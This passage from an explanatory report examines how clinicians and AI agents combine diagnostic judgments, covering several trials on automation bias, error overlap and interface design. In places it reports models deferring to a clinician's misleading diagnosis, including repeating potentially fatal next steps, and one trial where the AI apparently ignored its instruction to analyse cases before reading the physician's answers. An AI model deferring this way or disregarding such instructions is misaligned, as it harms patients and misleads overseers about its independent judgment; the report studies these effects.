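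The choice of model affected the report's quality more than the use of a structured format did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on every component and needed the fewest rounds to reach consensus. The consilium's structured reports also scored higher than the main specialist's opinion before the discussion, especially for ordering the patient's problems correctly and sticking to the facts.

This improvement doesn't show that the specialists had different skills. Bokov and colleagues point out that one model can improve its own answer by criticizing and rewriting it, and the model had many chances to do so in the consilium. They warn against treating role labels as validated specializations, and cite mixed results on whether assigning a persona improves a model's performance. They also cite a large benchmark in which clinical agent systems were only moderately more accurate than a single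 model, despite using more than ten times as much text.

Researchers could test directly whether the specialties are real by giving the "radiologist" and "cardiologist" agents the same thousand cases. If they are, each agent would do better in its own field, and the two would often fail on different patients. If the agents mostly failed together, a hospital should count them as roughly one participant. There is a better case for giving separate votes to specialist models like those in HetMedAgent, because each analyzes a different kind of data, and an electrocardiogram contains information that an echocardiogram report may lack.

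### When the clinician influences the agents

A clinician can also create false agreement by talking to the agents. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some versions differed only in how much they reasoned before answering. Each version first diagnosed the case alone. It then read the case again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and was instructed to do its own analysis.

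In one condition, the clinician was an expert whose list included the correct diagnosis. In the other, the list omitted the correct diagnosis, and the next steps were ones an inexperienced clinician might recommend.

The expert's list improved every version. On average, the AI's own list included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. With the misleading list, it did so 5.4 points less often, though the effect varied widely between models.

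| Model | Change after the misleading list (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |

On these averages, an AI would benefit from hearing the clinician as long as the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis more than about 21% of the time. But this threshold is the wrong test for a team, because an AI adds nothing by copying a disease the clinician has already thought of. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. Hearing the clinician first does harm when the clinician hasn't thought of the disease, and in those cases the AI may be the only participant that would have suggested it.

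The harm extends to treatment. Medical raters judged how dangerous each misleading next step could be. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones, GPT-5 with high reasoning 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11.1%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the AI explicitly that the clinician was uncertain also recovered accuracy in the three models where the researchers tried it, and kept the benefit of expert input.

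This influence changes the clinician's effective weight. Suppose the embolism agents read the clinician's estimate of 0.20 first and move 30% of the way towards it, from a mean of 0.75 to 0.585. The equal-weight average falls from 0.61 to 0.49, and the diagnosis changes to "no embolism". If b is the fraction that the agents move and w is the clinician's formal weight, the clinician's effective weight is

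w + (1 − w)b

The clinician's effective weight here is 0.475, almost twice the formal weight of 0.25. The agents also now seem closer to agreeing, which the clinician may take as confirmation.

Other experiments found that human input can help or harm. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, searched simulated conversations between a doctor agent and a patient for "fault points", the moments when the doctor agent is most open to outside influence. Correct interventions at these points raised diagnostic accuracy by as much as 40%, and incorrect or biased ones lowered it by up to 6%. Both figures are extremes from simulations on exam questions, so they don't indicate how much a typical clinician would help. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* summarizes a 2025 study by Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues in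 which input from real physicians improved AI models' performance on complex cases.

In a system like MDT-Room, the clinician corrects individual agents during the debate, so the agents gain the clinician's knowledge but lose some of their independence. This is worthwhile when the clinician supplies a fact, such as the result of an earlier scan, but much riskier when the clinician supplies a diagnosis.

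### Whether clinicians still improve accuracy

Studies can compare clinicians using AI with clinicians alone or with the AI alone. Only the comparison with the AI alone measures what clinicians add, so a study can find a large benefit from AI without showing that clinicians and AI together outperform the AI.

In the most recent overall analysis, which covered 52 studies, clinicians who used AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's article in the Hindustan Times. Fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI working alone, and some did worse. So AI usually helps clinicians, but in most of these studies one of the two alone did at least as well as the team.

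A review restricted to language models, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform it. The review describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

The effect of collaboration seems to depend on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. A meta-analysis of 106 human-AI experiments, discussed by the medical reference service epocrates, found that collaboration improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. In one medical example, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who used it scored 76%. Although they could consult GPT-4, these physicians lost most of its advantage. GPT-4 is several generations old, so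 a similar trial today could show a larger gap, unless physicians have become better at using such systems.

Clinicians may have useful information even when they make a team worse by overruling the AI in the wrong cases. In most of these experiments, the person saw the AI's advice and decided what to do with it, so the result reflects both what the person knew and how well they used the advice. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, a computer combined opinions that physicians and models had formed separately, and adding a physician improved every model.

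### MIRA's errors and the physicians'

A large head-to-head comparison lets us estimate how much useful information clinicians have. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated electronic health record. MIRA questions a patient by text, orders tests, reads the results, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. A second AI plays the patient and answers only from the history in a real patient's record.

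Four board-certified physicians worked through 311 of the same cases, covering eight conditions, in the same simulation. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of the cases correctly, and the physicians 78.1%. A second group, made up mostly of residents, scored 71.1%. The gap between MIRA and the board-certified physicians was widest for pancreatitis, at 95.2% to 78.6%, and there was little difference for pulmonary embolism.

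No physician worked with MIRA, so the study didn't test a team, but we can work out from the published figures how much their errors overlapped. MIRA was right in 273 cases and the physicians in 243, a difference of 30. The statistical test that Ferber and colleagues used depends only on the cases where exactly one side was right. Given the difference of 30, the exact P value of 0.000287 is possible only if MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and the physicians alone in 18.

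| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 |

The physicians were therefore right in 18 of the 38 cases that MIRA missed. If someone could always tell which of the two was right, the pair would be right 93.6% of the time, almost six percentage points more often than MIRA alone.

Both sides were wrong in 20 cases, compared with about eight if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.28, which suggests a real but partial overlap. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.5 in the earlier example, which concerned errors in probabilities. Pneumonia and urinary tract infections were comparatively difficult for everyone.

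Getting the extra six points would be hard. When only one side was right, it was MIRA 73% of the time, so a rule based only on overall accuracy would follow MIRA in every disagreement and gain nothing from the physician. The physician's knowledge helps only if something indicates that the case is one of the 18 that only the physician got right, for instance if the physician can say which finding MIRA misread.

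The simulation also left out much of what a clinician normally contributes. Neither MIRA nor the board-certified physicians could see or touch a patient, and they had to request the physical examination from the record. MIRA did so in 97.1% of cases and the physicians in 87.8%. In an emergency department, a doctor would often notice how ill someone looked without ordering anything. The physicians were also using an unfamiliar system, which probably lowered their scores.

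As AI models improve, physicians may have less to add. MIRA's base model was already outdated when the study appeared in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. A newer model might have got some of the 18 cases right.

### The Kenyan trial

Patients care about whether they recover, but most of these comparisons only assess the diagnosis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The clinics belong to Penda Health and rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine. The study randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a system that checks their notes in the background and alerts them when it finds a problem. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan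 Public (2026).

The officers with AI Consult wrote better records. A panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that it found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high for officers with AI Consult as for those without it. For the treatment plan, the odds were 1.71 times as high. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

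These improvements did not lead to a clear difference in patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and no benefit. Because treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in either group, even a trial this large could easily miss a modest effect.

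The trial had no group that received the AI's decisions without a clinician, so it measured what the AI added to the officers. Its data on alerts are more informative about what the officers added to the AI. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about the advice justified in only 28.4%.

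This looks like the opposite of automation bias, and it means the officers' judgment often reduced the AI's value. But the experts worked from written records, and an officer may have known, without recording it, that the patient couldn't pay for a test or had already tried the drug. Alerts also appear when the AI detects a possible mistake by the officer, so the cases with alerts don't represent the officers' work as a whole.

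The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the Gates Foundation funded the trial and that the researchers say others need to test whether the results apply in richer countries. A specialist with ten more years of training would presumably have more to add than a clinical officer, but would also make fewer errors for the AI to correct.

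### Counting the same evidence twice

The model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* separates what clinicians know from how well they use it. Let H be what the clinician knows and A what the AI reports. The value of a piece of information, v, is how much it can reduce the expected harm from wrong decisions if someone uses it as well as possible. The most a clinician can add to the AI is then

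v(H, A) − v(A)

This is never negative, because a perfect decision-maker could always ignore H. So if clinicians combined information correctly, the AI alone would never be a better choice than the AI with a clinician, although the clinician's contribution might shrink to almost nothing.

People often treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent, which economists call correlation neglect. The net benefit of advice is the value of its new information minus the harm from counting the shared evidence twice.

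The embolism example can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose one in five such patients has a clot, so the odds are 0.25. The clinician and the AI have both seen a blood test result that triples the odds. Only the clinician has the examination findings, which halve the odds. Only the AI has found a pattern in the patient's old records, which doubles them.

| Who decides | Calculation | Probability of a clot |
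|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 | 0.27 |
| AI alone | 0.25 × 3 × 2 | 0.60 |
| Both, combined correctly | 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 × 2 | 0.43 |
| Both, with the blood test counted twice | 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 0.5 × 2 | 0.69 |

The correct answer is 0.43, below the treatment threshold of 0.5, so the patient shouldn't be treated. A clinician who counts the blood test twice gets 0.69, which is further from the correct answer than either the clinician's or the AI's estimate alone. Three agents that had all seen the test would make this worse, because the clinician could count it four times.

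The model's predictions depend on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the clinician already has.

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | The pair, then the AI alone |
| Intermediate | The clinician alone, then the pair, then the AI alone |
| High | The clinician alone, then the AI alone |

When the AI's information has an intermediate overlap with the clinicians', a weak AI makes their diagnoses worse because they count the shared information twice. The hospital should withhold the AI's advice from them until the AI is good enough to outweigh this double counting. In every case, the AI alone eventually performs best, provided that it keeps improving and clinicians keep double counting.

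More favorably for clinicians, the overlap stays roughly constant if the AI improves by extracting more from the same sources. An AI that gets better at reading scans still doesn't learn what the clinician heard at the bedside. The overlap would rise if developers gave the AI a source that clinicians already used, such as a recording of the consultation.

Low overlap can also make the clinician's information far more useful than the clinician's accuracy suggests. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and the clinician and the AI each have separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 12. Either alone would put the probability at about 11%, too low to treat, so a clinician diagnosing unaided might miss every case. Combining their evidence raises the probability to 59%.

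Experimental economists have found correlation neglect in other settings, but it may not be permanent. People might learn how much an adviser's information overlaps with theirs if they find out afterwards who was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis of 106 experiments and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them the correct answer after each case. It argues that this explains the discouraging results for human–AI teams. Clinicians often work without such feedback too.

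## Which designs reduce automation bias

Clinicians who seldom find out whether a diagnosis was right have little chance to learn how far to trust the agents. Hospitals can't always provide that feedback, but they can decide when clinicians see AI advice, how much of it they see and how easily they can reject it. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly with a single AI adviser.

In all the experiments described here, the clinician gave the final answer and so had a formal weight of 1. The designs could change only the effective weight of the clinician's own judgment, which is 1 − a, where a is the weight of advice. An ideal design would lower a when the advice is wrong and keep it high when the advice is right.

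Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a design has reduced automation bias. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the AI adviser was wrong about 20, and the clinician was initially right about 15 of those. Suppose the clinician was also initially right about 60 of the other 80, and the hospital then redesigns the screen to make the AI's advice more persuasive.

| | Old screen | More persuasive screen |
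|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected after right advice | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right diagnoses abandoned after wrong advice | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 77 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Accuracy rises by five points even though automation bias gets worse. The hospital might reasonably keep the new screen because more patients get the right diagnosis. But if a later update makes the AI less accurate, clinicians using the new screen will accept more of its errors.

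### Recording a first judgment

Clinicians who write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice should notice more easily when the two conflict. Mock jurors also judged a radiologist less harshly when the radiologist read the images both before and after seeing the AI's result.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians consult an AI before or after writing their own answers. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Of these, 27 consulted the AI from the start. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI could then list where its answers and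 the physician's agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis.

Physicians who didn't know where the answers came from graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The two AI groups did not differ reliably. Physicians who saw the AI first scored an estimated 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, but it does not support the idea that making a judgment before seeing the AI improves accuracy.

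The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so the rise to 82% compares the same physicians before and after. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the rise may come simply from looking at a case twice.

The trial provides less evidence about wrong switches. In the second-opinion group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). A score could fall because the physician abandoned a correct diagnosis, or because they kept it and chose a worse test. The trial also doesn't report whether the AI's advice was wrong in those 12 cases. Physicians in the first-opinion group recorded nothing before seeing the advice, so their switches can't be counted. AI raised average scores in both groups, but the trial can't show which order produces less automation bias.

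However, the AI's answers matched the physician's more often when it had seen them, even though it was instructed to analyze each case before considering them. After reading some of the conversations, the researchers suspected that it wasn't following this instruction, so they compared 29 cases from each group. When the AI had seen a physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 14 of the 29 cases. When it hadn't, its list matched a physician's three diagnoses for the same case in only 1 of 29. For next steps, the figures were 15 and 7 of 29.

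The order that kept the physicians independent therefore made the AI less independent, the same problem Lopez and colleagues found. Software could prevent this by running the AI's analysis before giving it the physician's answers. With several specialist agents, each would have to record its estimate before any of them received the clinician's 0.20.

### Advice during or after the diagnosis

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* compares two similar workflows on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. The AI, PULSE, combines a medical language model with searches of the research literature. In the serial workflow, five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then read PULSE's output and could revise their answer. In the concurrent workflow, three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start.

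The table gives the range across the physicians in each group.

| | Serial | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 47.6–56.1% | 45.1–62.2% |
| Correlation with PULSE | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Physician right and PULSE wrong, or the reverse | 6.1–14.6% | 12.2–36.6% |

Accuracy was similar, but the physicians who made their own diagnosis first ended up agreeing with the AI more closely, which is the opposite of what supporters of an independent first judgment would expect.

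The published percentages show close agreement with PULSE, whose leading diagnosis was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. After seeing its output, each serial specialist was right in at most three of those 35 cases, while the concurrent physicians were right in three to 14.

This may not be the strong deference it appears to be, because the paper describes switches from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one as rare. If so, the serial specialists were seldom right about those 35 cases initially. They also used the advice to correct between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial mistakes.

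The comparison between the workflows is weak because the groups were small and contained different people, and only the concurrent group included residents. Those differences, rather than the timing of PULSE's output, might explain why the concurrent physicians disagreed with it more often. The paper suggests that they treated the output as one more source of information while they were still thinking. It also warns that physicians seemed more open to wrong suggestions that appeared early. The study can't measure how often this happened because the concurrent group gave no diagnoses before seeing the output.

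Showing the AI's answer later could plausibly increase or reduce automation bias. A clinician who sees it after finishing a case may treat it as an examiner's correction, but one who sees it at the start may never consider another diagnosis. A trial could show which effect is larger by randomly assigning similar physicians to each workflow and giving both groups some wrong advice.

Recording a clinician's first judgment also doesn't protect their influence by itself. If the hospital acts only on the revised diagnosis, the first judgment still has an effective weight of 1 − a, and recording it only makes a measurable.

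### Telling clinicians who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether reminding clinicians that they will have to answer for the diagnosis makes them more careful. They ran the study on a Chinese online platform between December 2025 and January 2026. They randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group.

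Every physician worked through ten short cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the physician made a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the software gave the physician the option to revise; otherwise, the physician moved on to the next case.

One group read that the clinician was fully responsible, and another that the clinician and the AI's developers were equally responsible. A third had "dynamic" responsibility, with reminders about accountability when the clinician and the AI disagreed. The control group received none of these interventions.

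| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% CI) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | – | 0.150 |
| Full clinician responsibility | 0.596 | 0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) | 0.383 |
| Prompts at disagreement | 0.717 | 0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) | 0.040 |

The prompts added about 1.25 correct diagnoses out of ten. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, which weakens the argument that accountability makes clinicians more careful. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but the confidence interval just includes zero.

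Responsibility in this trial meant who would answer for an error. Every physician made the final diagnosis alone, so the clinician's formal weight was 1 even in the equal group. These figures are therefore not evidence against giving the AI half of the vote.

The result also doesn't show whether an independent first judgment helps, because all four groups made one. But the prompts depended on that judgment, since software can't detect a disagreement until the clinician has recorded an opinion. A hospital copying the successful design would therefore need both the first judgment and the prompts.

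Physicians who received the prompts agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did, and about as often as the equal-responsibility group, so the prompts apparently didn't work by making physicians resist the AI. All four groups had started with similar accuracy, so the physicians with prompts seem to have chosen better when to change their minds, which is what a good design should help them do. But Liu and Wu don't report switches from right to wrong separately from switches from wrong to right, so their trial is evidence of higher accuracy but only weak evidence of less automation bias.

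The trial was also small. The physicians knew what they had been told about responsibility, and those who saw reminders at each disagreement may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to take more care. The gap of 0.040 in the last column probably compares averages, because a gap of that size on individual cases would require almost total confidence in right answers and almost none in wrong ones. The trial used exam cases, so nobody knows whether physicians would still read the prompts after seeing several hundred of them.

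Another weakness is that the software shows no prompt when the clinician and the AI agree on a wrong diagnosis. With several agents, the software could also show a prompt when one of them dissents. In the myelolipoma case, a clinician who sided with the majority would then have had to consider the argument for hemorrhage. Liu and Wu used only one adviser, so their trial didn't test whether this would help.

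### Withholding advice

If wrong advice misleads clinicians, a system could withhold its advice when its confidence is low, which computer scientists call selective prediction. This resembles escalation, but the clinician sees every patient and gets the AI's opinion on only some questions.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. The AI combined a neural network for chest X-rays with a model that used clinical data, and scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100.

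Each clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. In three of those six, at least one score was misleading. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the software replaced the misleading scores with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. This group first had to confirm that they understood the message to mean that the patient might or might not have the condition and that the clinician should make their own assessment.

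The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's scores were misleading.

| | Clinician alone | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Untreated despite having it (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Misleading scores lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered five. Accuracy was still seven points lower than with no AI. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the rise in false negatives was. Out of 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians working alone would leave 31 without it, and clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld its scores would leave 42 without it. Withholding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatment that misleading scores caused, but it didn't reduce undertreatment.

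Withheld scores still seem to have influenced clinicians, although in principle withholding a score should restore the full effective weight of the clinician's own judgment by leaving no number to move towards. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing score to mean that the AI hadn't found the disease. The scores that remained visible may also have made the other conditions come to mind more easily. For example, if the imaging agent withholds its score for a clot while the history agent reports probable heart failure, the clinician may treat the heart failure and forget about the clot. This omission error can occur even though the system has explicitly prompted the clinician to consider the clot.

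One possible solution is to withhold all of the AI's scores for a patient whenever one of them is doubtful. Jabbour and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task, in which people saw either all of the AI's input or none of it. Withholding the input reduced the harm from inaccurate advice. However, clinicians would also lose the scores that were right.

Experience with decision support tools might also help. With withheld scores, the false negative rate was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, and two points higher among those who had. But the experienced users were older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. Training alone may not be enough, since physicians in the ChatGPT trial by Qazi and colleagues followed wrong advice despite having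 taken an AI course.

The experiment gave selective prediction an advantage it wouldn't have in a hospital. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. A hospital's software would have to rely on its uncertainty estimates, so it would still show wrong scores to which it gave high confidence. Every clinician also treated the patients without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. The researchers couldn't count wrong switches, because clinicians treated different patients with and without the AI.

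### Explaining the advice

An explanation might show a clinician that the AI reached its conclusion for a bad reason, such as the presence of a ruler in the photograph of a mole. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that tools for identifying skin conditions often explain their predictions in some way.

A study in *Nature Medicine* from August 2026 found that these explanations affected physicians and laypeople differently. The technology site TechFeed describes two experiments. In one, 623 laypeople judged whether images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students distinguished between four conditions, including eczema and a skin lymphoma. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of support. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also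 saw an explanation, such as a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction or a few sentences from a language model.

The laypeople became more accurate with AI, but mainly because they relied on it heavily. The journalist Othman reports that they trusted the language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague, general ones more convincing. This matches the example of the more persuasive screen, which improves average accuracy but also leads people to follow more of the errors.

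Physicians resisted wrong advice better and did best when they saw the prediction without any explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Othman writes that the AI's errors did not affect them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, says that the effect fades sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear. This more cautious claim fits better with the other trials, in which wrong advice misled many physicians.

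The physicians and laypeople also did different tasks. One group chose between a melanoma and a mole, and the other chose between four kinds of rash, so training may not explain the whole difference between the groups. The result for physicians does not depend on that comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned physicians to different kinds of explanation.

Specialists may benefit more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) gave dermatologists explanations modeled on their own way of reasoning. In one part of the study, their balanced accuracy, which weights recognizing melanomas and harmless moles equally, was 84.0% with the AI's predictions alone and 86.3% with explanations as well. The improvement across the whole study was statistically significant and didn't depend on the dermatologists' self-reported experience.

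A dermatologist can check a claim about an irregular border against the image more easily than a family doctor can, which might explain why the two studies disagree. But an average gain of about two points may include both more corrected mistakes and more switches from right answers to wrong ones. In the study by Yan and colleagues, seeing an agent's steps seemed to help physicians accept correct answers more than it helped them spot wrong ones.

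Explanations don't change the clinician's formal weight, but they can raise or lower the effective weight. An explanation that exposes the AI's mistake lets clinicians keep their own diagnosis, while a fluent argument for the wrong disease makes them more likely to give it up. HospiMedica reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own assessment, and that the findings favor interfaces that make users commit to a first hypothesis. This is better evidence for having clinicians judge first than the comparison of workflows with PULSE, although it concerns explanations rather than advice in general.

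### Making it harder to override the AI

If clinicians can accept the AI's diagnosis with one click but must write a reason for rejecting it, busy ones have an incentive to agree.

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) studied this kind of friction in a simulation of mental health diagnosis. The AI rated the severity of a patient's depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, using data from 276 recorded interviews. A simulated psychologist could accept the rating, raise it, lower it or defer the decision. In half of the 480,000 simulated cases, overriding the AI required an extra confirmation step. The rate at which the psychologist accepted the AI's rating was 22.9 percentage points higher in those cases than in the rest.

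The effect is built into the program, so the number is not evidence about real psychologists. The simulated psychologist accepts, raises or lowers the rating at random, with preset probabilities. When friction is on, the program changes an override into an acceptance if the override's preset probability is below a certain limit. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for accepting the rating, 30% for raising it and 20% for lowering it. With a limit of 25%, every decision to lower the rating becomes an acceptance, and the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 70%. The size of the increase depends on the limit chosen.

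In a simulation by Cenacchi and colleagues, friction reduced upward overrides by two to three percentage points. They regard these overrides as unnecessary escalation and present friction as a guardrail that makes decisions more reliable. But higher acceptance of the AI's ratings is not evidence of better decisions, because in the published algorithm the simulated psychologist's choice depends on those ratings, preset tendencies and chance, not on whether the AI is right. If the AI has underrated a patient's depression, raising the rating is a correction, and friction would sometimes prevent it.

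The simulation still illustrates how an interface can increase deference while the clinician keeps full authority. The clinician's judgment has a formal weight of 1 and the screen has an override button, but the effective weight of that judgment falls. Such an interface could satisfy, at least on paper, a rule that clinicians must be able to override the AI.

Friction can make sense when the advice is nearly always right, as with a warning that a patient is allergic to a drug. Its value in diagnosis is harder to judge. If friction had led the board-certified physicians to defer to MIRA every time, their average accuracy would have improved, but 18 patients whose physician was originally right would have received a wrong diagnosis.

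A more neutral design would require the same effort for either choice. If the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's, the software could ask for one sentence of evidence whether or not the clinician switches. That would slow clinicians down both when they wrongly switch to the AI's diagnosis and when they wrongly keep their own, though clinicians in a hurry might then record whatever first diagnosis they expect the AI to agree with.

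### The missing test of a minimum weight

None of these experiments varied how much the clinician's opinion formally counted. They changed the order of the advice, the wording about responsibility, the number of scores on the screen, the explanation, or the effort needed to override the advice. A good result from any of these changes can't show that guaranteeing the clinician's opinion a minimum weight would reduce automation bias.

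Researchers can answer part of the question without a new trial. If clinicians record a first and a revised estimate, and the agents' estimates are on file, researchers can calculate the diagnosis each combination rule would have produced. From a single set of cases, they could count how many diagnoses a minimum clinician weight of 0.40 would have changed and how many of those changes would have been right.

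That calculation assumes that the rule doesn't affect how clinicians behave, which needs to be tested in an experiment. Researchers would have to tell clinicians the rule in advance and keep everything else the same, including the cases, the agents' advice and when it appears. One group's final answers would count fully, a second group's would be weighted by accuracy, and a third group's would be weighted by accuracy with a minimum weight of 0.40. For half of each group, the rule could use the first estimate instead of the revised one, which would separate the effect of the minimum from the effect of using the first estimate.

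The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong switches from 40% to 30%, each group would need about 350 cases in which the clinician was right at first and the agents were wrong. If each clinician supplied three such cases, each group would need nearly 120 clinicians, more than Liu and Wu had in all four of their groups combined. The number needed would be somewhat higher still, because answers from the same clinician tend to be similar.
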